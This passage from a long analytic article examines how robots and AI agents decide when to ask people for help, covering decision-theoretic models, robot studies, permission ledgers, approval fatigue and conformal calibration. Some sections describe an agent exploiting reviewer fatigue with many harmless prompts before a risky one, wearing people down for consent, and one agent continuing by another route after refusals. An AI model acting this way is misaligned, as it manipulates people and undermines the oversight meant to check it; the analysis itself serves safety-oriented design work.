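*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes an agent that can't ask a person to open a door. To put numbers on that case, suppose the robot knows that the person wants the blue bowl, worth 10 as before, but the bowl is in a locked pantry. A flatmate has the key and opens the door 80% of the time if the robot asks, and never otherwise. Asking lowers the robot's utility by 1.

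For an ordinary robot, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 for asking and 0 for staying silent. An LCDT robot decides as if it couldn't affect the flatmate's decision. If its prior probability of asking is 50%, it puts the chance of an open door at 40% whether it asks or not. Assuming it expects to try the door later either way, asking scores 3 and staying silent scores 4, so it waits by the door without asking.

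In a comment on the post, Holtman notes that the cut suppresses an agent's incentive to control or deceive bystanders into helping it. A polite request and a trick both work by changing what the flatmate does, and the cut removes the agent's credit for both.

### The value of control

The value of control, the most the robot should pay the wizard, also measures what it lacks at the pantry.

| What the robot has | Expected payoff |
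|---|---|
| No way to ask | 0 |
| No way to ask, but perfect knowledge of what everyone wants | 0 |
| The chance to ask the flatmate | 7 |
| The chance to ask, and advance knowledge of whether the flatmate would agree | 7.2 |
| A wizard who opens the door | 10 |

If the robot cannot ask, information about people's wishes is worth nothing and control of the door is worth 10. A request is an unreliable form of control that gets the door open 80% of the time. Once the robot can ask, knowing the flatmate's reply in advance is worth only 0.2, because it would save a wasted request one time in five.

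Shachter and Heckerman also define the "value of do", the benefit of forcing a variable to take a particular value. In their example, a firm sees a demand forecast before choosing its inventory. Forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" wouldn't raise profit, because the forecast would then give no information about demand. The firm should pay for a more accurate forecast instead.

A robot scored on the person's wish gains only from more accurate answers about the bowls, as with the forecast. But at the pantry, forcing the door open is worth the full 10. The robot therefore benefits from compliance itself, however it gets it, so requests for physical help are harder to make safe than requests for clarification.

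This is also why the repair for clarifications doesn't work here. That repair used the payoff u(w, π(y)), in which the answer y matters only as evidence of the wish w. Under that payoff, nothing the flatmate does in response to the pantry request can change the score directly, and asking scores −1. The payoff has to be u(w, y, π(y)), where y now includes whether the flatmate opened the door, so that the robot can count a change in the flatmate's behaviour. Adding y restores the score of 7, and holding the wish fixed contributes nothing to it.

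Shachter and Heckerman warn that calculations like these assume that an intervention affects the rest of the world only through its target. They recall the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. Asking a flatmate for help has milder side effects, but it still interrupts them and may make them less willing to help next time.

### Robots that need passers-by

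Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots are mobile office robots without arms, so they can't press an elevator button. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012), in *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, describe how one of them carried objects, delivered messages and escorted visitors across four floors. Its planner finds the cheapest route and marks a stop wherever the robot can't continue alone. An elevator ride has three stops:

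1. Outside the elevator, the robot asks someone to press the call button, say which elevator is arriving and hold the door.
2. Inside, it asks someone to press the button for its floor.
3. On arrival, it needs someone to confirm that this is the right floor.

At these stops, the robot needs both physical help and information. If someone names the wrong floor, the robot gets out, works out where it is and asks for help again. It can recover from bad information this way, but it always needs someone to press the buttons. The robot asks people who are already taking the elevator, because they would press the buttons anyway.

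Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, consider what the robot should do when nobody is there. It can wait, or it can fetch someone from an office. The expected cost of trying an office is

T + α[A + w(H + hU + (1 − e)F) + (1 − w)N] + (1 − α)N.

T is the cost of the robot's trip, α is the chance that someone is in, A is the cost of interrupting them, and w is the chance that they agree. H is the cost of the helper's walk to the elevator. With probability h, the helper finds someone there who could have helped instead, which adds a cost U. The helper succeeds with probability e, and F is the cost of failure. N is the cost of looking elsewhere.

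The chance w is a prediction of how a person will react to the robot. If the designer made the scoring model assume that people stay silent whatever the robot does, w would be zero in that model, and the robot would have no reason to look for anyone.

Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people and found that their willingness to help a robot depended on how recently and how often it had asked them before. After a useful trip to the elevator, 69% said they would help again within eight hours, compared with only 47% if someone else had already been there. These are stated preferences, and people may behave differently when a robot actually asks them.

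In the first deployment, the robot waited at the elevator for help. It completed 66 tasks that required help, waiting about a minute on average. That was surprisingly quick, because earlier observations had found someone using the elevator only once every five to ten minutes. People had been following the robot out of interest. Once the novelty had worn off, the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before going to look for help in the offices. A designer who measured compliance in the first week would therefore overestimate it.

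Carnegie Mellon University later announced that the robots had travelled 1,000 km, so the arrangement lasted well beyond the first trials. More recent work models the helpers in more detail. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (2021), Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues used an online study to learn how helpful people are to an office robot. They wanted to balance the annoyance of frequent requests against the tasks a robot leaves unfinished if it rarely asks. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (2021) covers how a robot searches for people who will walk with it to the place where it needs them.

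### Choosing words by predicting the listener

The CoBots use stock phrases to ask for help. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) built a team of robots that writes its own requests while assembling IKEA furniture. A table takes 48 steps to assemble, and something went wrong about once every two minutes.

Before and after each step, the system compares the state of the world with the state the plan requires. If a condition fails, it works out what a person could do to fix it, such as handing over a particular table leg. It then searches for the sentence that maximises

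P(the listener understands the intended action | sentence, scene).

"Give me the white leg" is a poor request if there are several white legs, so the robot says "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." It waits up to 60 seconds for help.

In an online test, people read a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response.

| How the robot worded the request | Correct choices |
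|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Sentence that best describes the action, ignoring other readings | 52% |
| Sentence chosen by predicting the listener | 64% |
| Sentence written by the researchers | 94% |

The first result is no better than guessing. In a second test, 16 people worked on their own assembly task and helped the robots when asked. They made no errors in 78% of interventions after the specific requests and in 57% after "Please help me". They satisfied 80% of the specific requests within a minute, compared with 70% of the others, but with so few people that difference could be chance. Experimenters had to step in 34 times to protect the hardware or end a software loop, so the robots often needed help they had no way to request.

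An objective that held the listener's response fixed would rank all these sentences equally. This use of influence is still fairly benign, because the model predicts what the listener will understand, not whether they will agree. The robot can therefore raise its score by being clear but not by applying pressure.

### Recording permission separately from belief

Now suppose the pantry is unlocked but belongs to the flatmate, who lets the robot in 80% of the time when it asks. Deducting a fixed amount for entering without permission doesn't ensure that the robot respects a refusal. If the deduction is 1, the robot scores 9 by walking straight in and 8.8 by asking first, so it doesn't ask. If the deduction is 2, it scores 8 by walking straight in and 8.6 by asking first, so it asks. But it then goes in even if the flatmate says "no", because entering still adds 8 to its score. A deduction above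 10 would stop it, but not if a later task were worth more than the deduction.

In their survey of proactive service agents, Tang and colleagues therefore argue that authorisation can't be only a penalty, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. They record permissions separately, in a ledger that lists which objects and actions a person has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Verified consent, changes of scope and revocations can update the ledger. The agent may be 99% sure that the flatmate wouldn't mind it entering the pantry, but that estimate belongs with its beliefs and doesn't authorise it to enter.

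At each step, the agent can choose only actions that the ledger permits and that carry an acceptably small probability of severe harm. If it doesn't know whether an action is authorised, it can't take that action, but it can still ask for authorisation. As with any escalation, the request has to reach someone with the authority to grant it.

Tang and colleagues' formula for the value of a question includes the ledger. Let b be the agent's belief, κ the ledger and c the cost of asking. The net value of asking is

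E[V(b_y, κ_y)] − V(b, κ) − c,

where b_y and κ_y are the belief and the ledger after answer y. With an 80% chance of a "yes", asking to enter the pantry is worth 7. If the robot were certain of a "yes", the answer would teach it nothing, but asking would be worth 10 − 1 = 9 because it would change the ledger.

The ledger controls what the agent may do, but it doesn't give an influence-ignoring agent a reason to ask. If the scoring model holds the flatmate's reply fixed at silence, the ledger never changes in that model, so asking scores −1 again. If the designer includes the ledger's change in the score, the robot gains from every "yes", including one it gets by wearing the flatmate down. Verification confirms that the flatmate agreed, but not that they agreed freely. Limits on purpose and duration at least reduce what a single "yes" is worth to the robot. Tang and colleagues offer the framework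 as a language for analysis and don't claim that existing systems implement it.

### Letting some requests through the cut

A designer can keep a causal cut but exempt a fixed list of requests, such as "Please open the door" and "May I come in?" The robot then gets credit for what people do in response to those requests and no others.

The designer can exempt the request and still hold the flatmate's response function fixed. Suppose flattering the flatmate first subtracts 0.5 from the score and raises compliance from 80% to 95%. If the robot gets full credit for the open door, flattering and then asking scores 9.5 − 1.5 = 8, compared with 7 for asking alone. If the response function is held fixed, the scoring model still uses 80%, so flattering and then asking scores only 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, and the robot just asks.

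In LCDT, the exemption restores the full 7 only if the robot already expects to go through the door once it opens, because LCDT also cuts the link to the robot's own later choices. In any design, the robot can't ask for help that isn't on the list, so it is stuck if a chair blocks the pantry and the list doesn't mention chairs. The designer also gives up protection against pressure within the request itself, because a response function has a separate entry for each wording and so gives a pleading request credit for working better than a plain one.

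Fixing the wording closes that gap, but the robot can no longer adapt a request to the scene, which can matter a lot. In Tellex and colleagues' study, hand-written sentences refined for 20 particular situations did best, and templates that would work anywhere did much worse. The choice of sentence also matters when the situation never changes. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) studied a tour robot that needs visitors to press elevator buttons, and its title gives the result. A compromise is to let the robot choose the clearest description of the object it needs and fix the rest of the wording. Even then, the robot can choose whom to ask, when and how often.

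The designer can instead have another system send the request. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does something similar. According to Euronews' *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (2026), a car can't leave if a passenger has left a door open, so a pilot scheme in Atlanta alerts nearby DoorDash delivery drivers. The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* describes an offer of $6.25 plus $5 for proof, and Fortune (2026) puts the top payment at $24. Payment also influences people, and a driving system that could set the price could strongly influence whether they help.

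If a separate system sends the requests, the robot's own objective can still ignore how requests change people's answers, but the robot then doesn't plan on getting help. If its scoring model treats the pantry door as permanently shut, the robot has no reason to go there, so the other system never finds it waiting outside. CoBot travels to the elevator because its planner expects someone to press the button. The designer must therefore put that expectation into the robot's planner or let the other system choose the route. Putting it into the planner restores the robot's incentive to get help, perhaps by appearing stuck when it isn't.

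Better hardware can sometimes remove the need to ask for help, but an agent that needs the flatmate's permission still has to ask for it. Waymo and DoorDash expect future cars to have automated doors, and Veloso and colleagues trained CoBot to read the elevator's floor numbers with its camera.

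## When the wording and number of requests change the answers

In most of the examples so far, the designer told the robot how reliable each answer would be. In practice, reliability depends on how the robot words a request and how many requests the person has already received. The robot controls both, so it influences the answers it gets whether or not its objective accounts for that influence.

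### How wording changes answers

*Continuous and binary sets of responses differ in the field* reports an experiment with 360 households in Honduras that compared yes-or-no questions with ratings from 0 to 10. People were 13% more likely to agree when the choice was yes or no. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree regardless of a question's content "acquiescence". The yes-or-no format also shortened interviews by 2.1 minutes, or 42%, so an agent whose objective penalizes the time people spend answering would favor it.

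An agent can't correct for people's tendency to agree by discounting every "yes". In a survey for *Predictors and prevalence of support for white nationalism in the United States*, researchers reversed the wording of one item to check whether this tendency had inflated the measured support. Measured support was 9 percentage points higher with the reversed wording.

The form of a question can also help people answer. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), people answered questions by choosing from options or writing free text, with or without a conversational AI. The AI made chosen answers clearer by 0.50 on the study's scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.71). It made free-text answers clearer by 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41), but clearer answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

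Wording also affects people's willingness to give physical help. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) compared playful requests with requests framed as care or as work. People were significantly more willing to help after playful requests than after work requests (p = 0.004). Willingness after caring requests fell in between, and no other overall difference was significant. People who didn't respond to the playful or caring requests failed to do so because they hadn't fully understood them, so a style that makes people more willing to help can also make the request less clear.

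None of these studies tested leading questions, so the figures in the bowl example are still assumptions. In that example, when the robot asks "The blue one, right?", 95% of people who want blue say "yes", and so do 50% of those who want white. Suppose the robot assumes that every question gets a correct answer 90% of the time.

| | What the robot believes | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing "yes" | 58% | 77% |
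| Chance that blue is right after a "yes" | 93% | 74% |
| Chance that white is right after a "no" | 86% | 87% |
| Value of the question before its cost | 7 | 3.1 |

The robot is nearly right about "no" but badly wrong about "yes". With the original payoffs, it still brings the right bowl for each answer, because 74% is above the 67% it needs before bringing blue. But because it values both questions equally, it will choose the leading one if that is slightly less trouble to answer, with a penalty of 0.9 instead of 1. It will then expect a payoff of 6.1 and get 2.2.

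With higher stakes, the robot also acts when it shouldn't. If the wrong bowl had a payoff of −40, the robot should bring blue only if it is at least 80% sure. It would still bring blue after a "yes", which would change its expected payoff by 0.57 × 10 − 0.20 × 40 = −2.3, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

Experience can make the error worse. A robot that puts the leading question to many people will hear "yes" 77% of the time. If it still assumes that answers are 90% reliable, it will conclude that 84% of people want the blue bowl, when only 60% do.

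### When asking changes what people do

Questions can affect people's later behaviour as well as their answers. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests in which researchers asked people what they intended to do or predicted they would do. Asking changed behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations on average. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviours, and among students.

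*Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* describes one study in which students asked about their intentions to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later, and another in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later. But Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on the meta-analysis, note that another review reached a different conclusion, and they consider the case for using the effect in public health "currently limited". Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), who reviewed 43 randomised studies in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, warn that such changes in behavior can bias medical trials.

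The design that holds the person's wish fixed assumes that asking doesn't change the wish. But if a question moved people towards blue by 0.24 standard deviations, the share who want blue would rise from 60% to about 69%, assuming preference strength follows a bell curve. In the earlier example, praise raised the share to 90%. The real effect of a question on bowl choice is probably smaller, since choosing a blue bowl isn't especially virtuous. An effect is more likely, and perhaps welcome, when a health assistant asks "Do you plan to take your tablets?"

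### Repeated alerts and approvals

Hospital software often interrupts clinicians with warnings. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites earlier research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some staff ignored alarms or turned them off.

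Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through, or they may be desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. An agent could reduce overload by waiting for a quiet moment, but it would have to stop repeating itself to avoid desensitisation.

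People who approve the actions of AI agents show a similar decline. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt partway through a session. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Fatigue can't explain that, so reducing the number of prompts would not make this kind of review reliable.

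*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also complicates the fatigue explanation. In its experiment, 113 participants with no professional software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in this group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). People had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fewer prompts, but it does show that fewer prompts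 don't guarantee more careful answers.

Evidence from real work suggests that scrutiny declines, but it doesn't rule out growing trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approvals of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, and the agents may have improved.

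In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. An agent that sees a run of approvals could therefore mistake habit for growing trust. Some people stop reviewing altogether by turning on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. With this setting on, the answer is always "yes", so the agent can't learn anything from it.

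People's attention declines more for some kinds of request than for others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People can also be patient with robots. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), all 38 participants helped a robot through repeated failures, although one pair did so only after an experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. How people treat a robot during a laboratory visit is a poor guide to how they would treat one at home every day.

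### How many questions the bowl robot should ask

Suppose the robot gets a series of separate bowl requests, each with the original odds and payoffs. The person's reliability starts the day at 0.9, and each question lowers it by 0.03 for the rest of the day.

| Question | Reliability | Value after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.90 | 6.00 |
| 3rd | 0.84 | 4.20 |
| 6th | 0.75 | 1.50 |
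| 9th | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 10th | 0.63 | −0.18 |

Only the first nine questions are worth asking, because by the tenth, reliability has fallen below the break-even point of 9/14, or about 0.64. If each question lowered reliability by half as much, roughly twice as many would be worth asking.

Asking until the next question is no longer worthwhile is best only when every decision matters equally. Suppose nine ordinary requests arrive in the morning, and the robot knows that one with ten times the payoffs will arrive in the evening. The first morning question gains 6 but reduces the value of the evening question by 9, from 70 to 61. The robot therefore does best to leave the bowls alone all morning and save its only question for the evening.

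| What the robot assumes | Questions asked | Actual payoff for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability is always 0.9 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Reliability falls, but not because of its questions | 10 | 31.7 |
| Each question lowers reliability | 1 | 69 |

The first robot expects to earn 123. It treats the person's answers as equally reliable morning and evening, so it brings whichever bowl the person names and loses 12 on the decision that matters most. The second robot knows how tired the person is at each moment and acts only on answers that are reliable enough. It still asks too often because its calculation leaves out how each question makes later answers less reliable.

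A designer can create the second robot by holding the person's current response function fixed when scoring each question. The robot then gets no credit for flattering the person into agreeing, but it also loses no points for tiring them. Using the morning's response function instead produces the first robot. Holding only the person's wish fixed avoids both errors, provided the scoring model includes fatigue.

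Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system called FALCON to decide which images to classify itself and which to send to a person. It assumes that accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up and then follows

accuracy after n cases = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp[k(n − m)]),

where k sets how steeply accuracy falls and m is the point at which it is halfway between the peak and the floor. Each case sent to the person adds 1 to n. FALCON was more accurate than four kinds of system that assume constant human accuracy, on all four image collections and for every division of the work. But the tests simulated people with the same type of fatigue curve that FALCON had trained on, so they show that accounting for fatigue helps when the curve is roughly right. They don't show that real people follow it.

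### When the robot's questions change its calibration data

KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask, guarantees coverage only if new requests resemble its calibration cases. Suppose flatmates learn that the robot usually checks, so they start saying "the bowl" instead of "the white bowl". The language model then gives the right option lower scores. If that option falls below the cut-off of 0.30 in 20% of requests instead of 10%, coverage drops from 90% to 80%.

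Tired people cause a different failure if they choose the wrong bowl from the set. Coverage stays the same, but the robot completes fewer tasks correctly.

The designer can recalibrate on the new requests, but the new cut-off changes how often the robot asks, and people may then change how they speak to it again. Researchers call this performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it was meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, represents the change with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data its own deployment produces. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2020 proof by Perdomo and colleagues that repeated retraining reaches a stable model. The proof requires a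 smooth, strongly convex loss function and some regularity in how the data change with the model.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, work out how this feedback affects coverage. They measure the strength of the feedback with a number L. Replacing one predictor with another changes the probability of any event by at most L times the distance between the predictors.

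If L is below 1, a useful guarantee is possible. Suppose the deployed predictor is within a distance ε of a stable one, and the designer calibrates it on fresh cases collected after deployment. For a target error rate α, coverage under the stable predictor's data is then at least

1 − α − Lε.

With a 90% target, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, coverage is at least 85%. Feedback also multiplies the amount of data needed by about 1/(1 − L)², so a robot that needs 400 calibration cases without feedback would need about 1,600 when L is 0.5 and 40,000 when L is 0.9. It needs more data because feedback amplifies small errors. If two groups of users differ by δ in how they respond to the same predictor, the gap can grow to δ/(1 − L) by the time each system settles.

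If L is 1 or more, no procedure with a limited amount of data can guarantee the target coverage in every environment with that much feedback, unless its prediction sets always include every option. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove this with two environments that are too similar for the available data to distinguish. Feedback amplifies the small difference until the right answer is almost always 1 in the first environment and almost always 0 in the second. A set that excludes either answer will therefore miss the right one almost every time in one of the environments. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem, so the remedy is to weaken the feedback.

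They also tested the idea on credit-scoring data with simulated applicants who adjusted their details to suit the model. As the applicants adjusted more, the coverage of intervals calibrated on the old data fell well below the 90% target. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage near 90%, but with wider intervals. In KnowNo, a wider interval corresponds to a larger prediction set, which means more questions, so restoring coverage could tire people further.

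This theory doesn't describe fatigue well, because its distribution map depends only on the predictor in use, and a tired person's answers depend on how many questions came before. The theory would apply better to a household that has settled into stable habits than to one person whose answers get worse over an afternoon.

Other conformal methods handle narrower kinds of feedback. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) allows earlier data to influence which cases come next, but requires the relationship between inputs and right answers to stay fixed. That would cover a robot whose questions change which chores people give it, but not people who start using "the bowl" to mean the white one because they expect the robot to check. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that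 conformal prediction can in theory extend to any joint distribution, but describe the general case as "exceedingly impractical to compute". Their practical algorithms cover only some shifts in the inputs.

Another option is to keep adjusting the cut-off. *Performative Risk Control* (2025), which studies calibration under this kind of feedback, describes a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès that continuously re-estimates a single parameter. To use this method, the robot would need to find out whether its earlier prediction sets contained the right option, and people too tired to answer carefully may not tell it.

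### Whether the agent should predict its effect on people

An agent with a model of how people react to its requests can use it to choose clear questions and avoid wearing people out, but it can also use it to steer them toward the answer its objective favors.

The best practical case for letting the agent have such a model comes from a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) collected reports of how much effort different questions took. The reports came from 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who imitated such limitations and 89 people without them. The robot predicts the workload of its next question from the questions it has already asked. It asks how to pick up a piece of food only if its best guess might be worse than the runner-up by enough to justify that workload. In a test with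 19 people, its success rate was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and the change in workload was 47% lower than with a robot that always asked.

The same work shows how such a model can make a robot ask too few questions. In simulation, the robot's average success was 0.67 when its workload model came from people without limitations. It fell to 0.34 when the model came from people with limitations and the therapists, because the robot asked less often. A robot that never asked scored 0.29, and one that always asked scored 0.73. If a designer gives workload too much weight, the robot could therefore succeed less often for the people who most need help.

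The case against is that fatigue makes people easier to exploit. An agent rewarded for completing tasks, and able to predict the decline that Anthropic measured, would have a reason to send dozens of harmless prompts before the one that matters. It could also ask at the time of day when people are most tired, or phrase a risky command to sound routine.

A model of people's mistakes also gives the agent a reason to disregard what they say. If it believes that busy people refuse requests by reflex, it may give little weight to a "no". One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused an agent's requests several times, but the agent continued by another route. The practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary.

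Withholding a model of how requests affect people's answers doesn't reliably stop an agent from leading or tiring them. If training rewards approvals, it will favour whatever wording and timing get more of them, even if nothing in the agent explicitly represents fatigue. Without the model, the agent also lacks the information it needs to avoid these effects.

How the agent is scored matters more. A robot scored against the bowl the person originally wanted does worse when the person is tired, but an agent scored on approvals does better. The case for modelling these effects is therefore strong when the agent asks for clarification and much weaker when it asks for permission.

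## Letting a rule, not the objective, decide when to ask

A rule outside the robot's objective can send the question "Which bowl do you mean?", so the objective doesn't have to give the robot a reason to ask. The robot only has to choose a bowl after hearing the reply.

A robot whose objective ignores its influence over answers can still use what a person has already said. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues' agent took the short route once an accident had put the person in the river. The table gives the real expected payoffs when there is no note to read.

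| Objective | The robot decides whether to ask | A rule sends the neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 6 |
| Path-specific, silence as baseline | 0 | 6 |
| Path-specific, asking as baseline | between −8 and 0 | 6 |
| LCDT | 0 | 6 |

With asking as the baseline, the robot already assumed that it would hear a reply, and the rule makes that assumption true.

The counterfactual oracle is an exception because it earns reward only in episodes where nobody reads its messages. It can infer from a reply that the episode doesn't count and that it gains nothing by bringing the right bowl. The designer could instead let someone read the rule's question in the rewarded episodes and keep hiding the robot's own messages. The robot doesn't write that question, so it can't use it to sway the reader.

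The triggers described below weren't designed for influence-ignoring agents, so the case for combining the two rests on this argument, not on a test.

### Asking whenever the leading option is below 80%

A rule could make the robot ask the neutral question whenever its belief in its leading option is below 80%. At 60%, the robot asks, and either reply raises its belief in the named bowl above 80%, so it stops asking. It then brings that bowl, for an expected payoff of 6.

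The rule depends only on the belief, so it does less well when other things change.

| Situation | What the rule does | Expected payoff | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue at 60%, original payoffs | asks | 6 | 6, by asking |
| Blue at 85%, original payoffs | doesn't ask | 5.5 | 6.35, by asking |
| Blue at 60%, all bowl payoffs divided by 20 | asks | −0.65 | 0, by doing nothing |
| Blue at 60%, people who want white nearly as happy with blue | asks | 8.2 | 9.2, by bringing blue |
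| Blue at 95%, blue worth −1,000 to anyone who wants white | doesn't ask | 0 | 2.55, by asking |

In the last row, the robot leaves both bowls alone because it still uses the payoffs to choose what to bring. If the rule also made the robot act on any belief above 80%, the expected payoff would be −40.5.

With the original payoffs, a threshold of 80% is too low. Let p be the probability the robot assigns to blue. Once p passes 9/11, or about 82%, hearing "white" no longer justifies bringing the white bowl, and asking has an expected payoff of 11p − 3. Bringing blue without asking has an expected payoff of 30p − 20. The two are equal at 17/19, so the rule should have the robot ask up to about 89%. A designer can calculate this threshold beforehand, using a model in which questions change what people say, and give the robot only the result. The robot's objective then doesn't need to account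 for the effect of asking. But the threshold is right only for the payoffs and reliability the designer assumed.

The rule also needs a limit. If the person never answers, the belief stays at 60% and the agent keeps asking. Fatigue causes a similar loop. In the earlier fatigue example, reliability has fallen to 0.84 by the third question of the day, so hearing "white" raises the belief in white only to 78%. The agent then asks again, which tires the person further. A cap on the number of questions stops this, but the agent may use them on less important requests. On the day with nine ordinary requests and an important one in the evening, a cap of one question earns 6 if the agent asks at the first opportunity and 69 if it waits until the evening.

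A threshold can also make an agent stop asking too early. *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (2020) tested a simulated agent that learned by trial and error. An expert took over the agent's turn whenever the estimated value of its best move was below a threshold. The agent asked constantly at first because it didn't yet know what to do, and it did much better than an agent without help. After about ten episodes, it began to rely on itself and became less efficient. The researchers think it had gained confidence in moves that made progress but weren't the best ones.

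### Other triggers

KnowNo, the conformal system of Ren and colleagues, replaces the 80% threshold with a calibrated cut-off. With two bowls and a cut-off of 0.30, both bowls stay in the set, and KnowNo asks, as long as the higher score is at most 0.70. If the blue bowl scores 0.75, KnowNo brings it without asking, for an expected payoff of 2.5, although asking would have earned 6.

With **a fixed list**, the robot must ask a person before taking any listed action, however confident it is. Suppose "bring a bowl" is on the list, and the robot asks the neutral question and chooses again after the reply. At 60% confidence, the robot's best choice is to do nothing, so it never proposes bringing a bowl and the rule never triggers a question that would have been worth 6. At 75%, it proposes bringing the blue bowl, which triggers the question and raises the expected payoff from 2.5 to 6. At 99%,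 the rule still triggers the question, and the expected payoff drops from 9.7 to 8.7 if the robot can weigh the reply against what it already knew, or to 6 if it has to obey the reply. A list can therefore stop rash actions, but it doesn't help a robot that is too unsure to act.

**A separate asking module** has its own objective. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) started with a ready-made navigation policy that reached its goal 52.3% of the time without help. It added a second policy that receives the goal and the first policy's encoded view of the scene, then chooses at each step whether to carry on or call a person. The second policy earns reward for completed tasks and loses it for unnecessary human actions. In the bowls example, a module like this could value the question at 6 while the main robot's objective still valued it at −1.

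The researchers used a route planner to stand in for the person during training, so the module learned from a helper that never tired or misunderstood. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. Their agent never meets an expert during training, and afterwards it has to cope with both new surroundings and the expert's interventions. An agent trained that way can't learn which requests sway an expert, but it also can't learn from experience which ones help.

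**Imitation** trains a policy to ask when a teacher would. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018) compares a learned help-requesting policy with its teacher and with agents that never ask, ask at random steps, or ask continuously from the start until their budget runs out. Pure imitation doesn't reward the policy for the replies it gets, so it doesn't push the policy to ask questions that sway people. But the policy copies the teacher's habits, including any leading questions.

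It also copies how often the teacher asks, which may be wrong for a robot that knows less. Suppose a human housekeeper nearly always knows which bowl the person wants and asks only 5% of the time. If the robot can't tell when the housekeeper would ask, it will ask at random 5% of the time and otherwise do nothing, for an expected payoff of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3.

### Algorithms that query a mentor

Some learning algorithms come with a proof about how often they ask for help. In each round, the agent either acts alone or asks a mentor, a person or trusted policy that shows it what to do. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes a simple case where an agent labels users' queries by guessing from an expert's past labels or by asking the expert. The queries arrive independently from a fixed distribution, so asking the expert about one query can't change the next.

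*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, nearly as well as its mentor does. Its first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that queries the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

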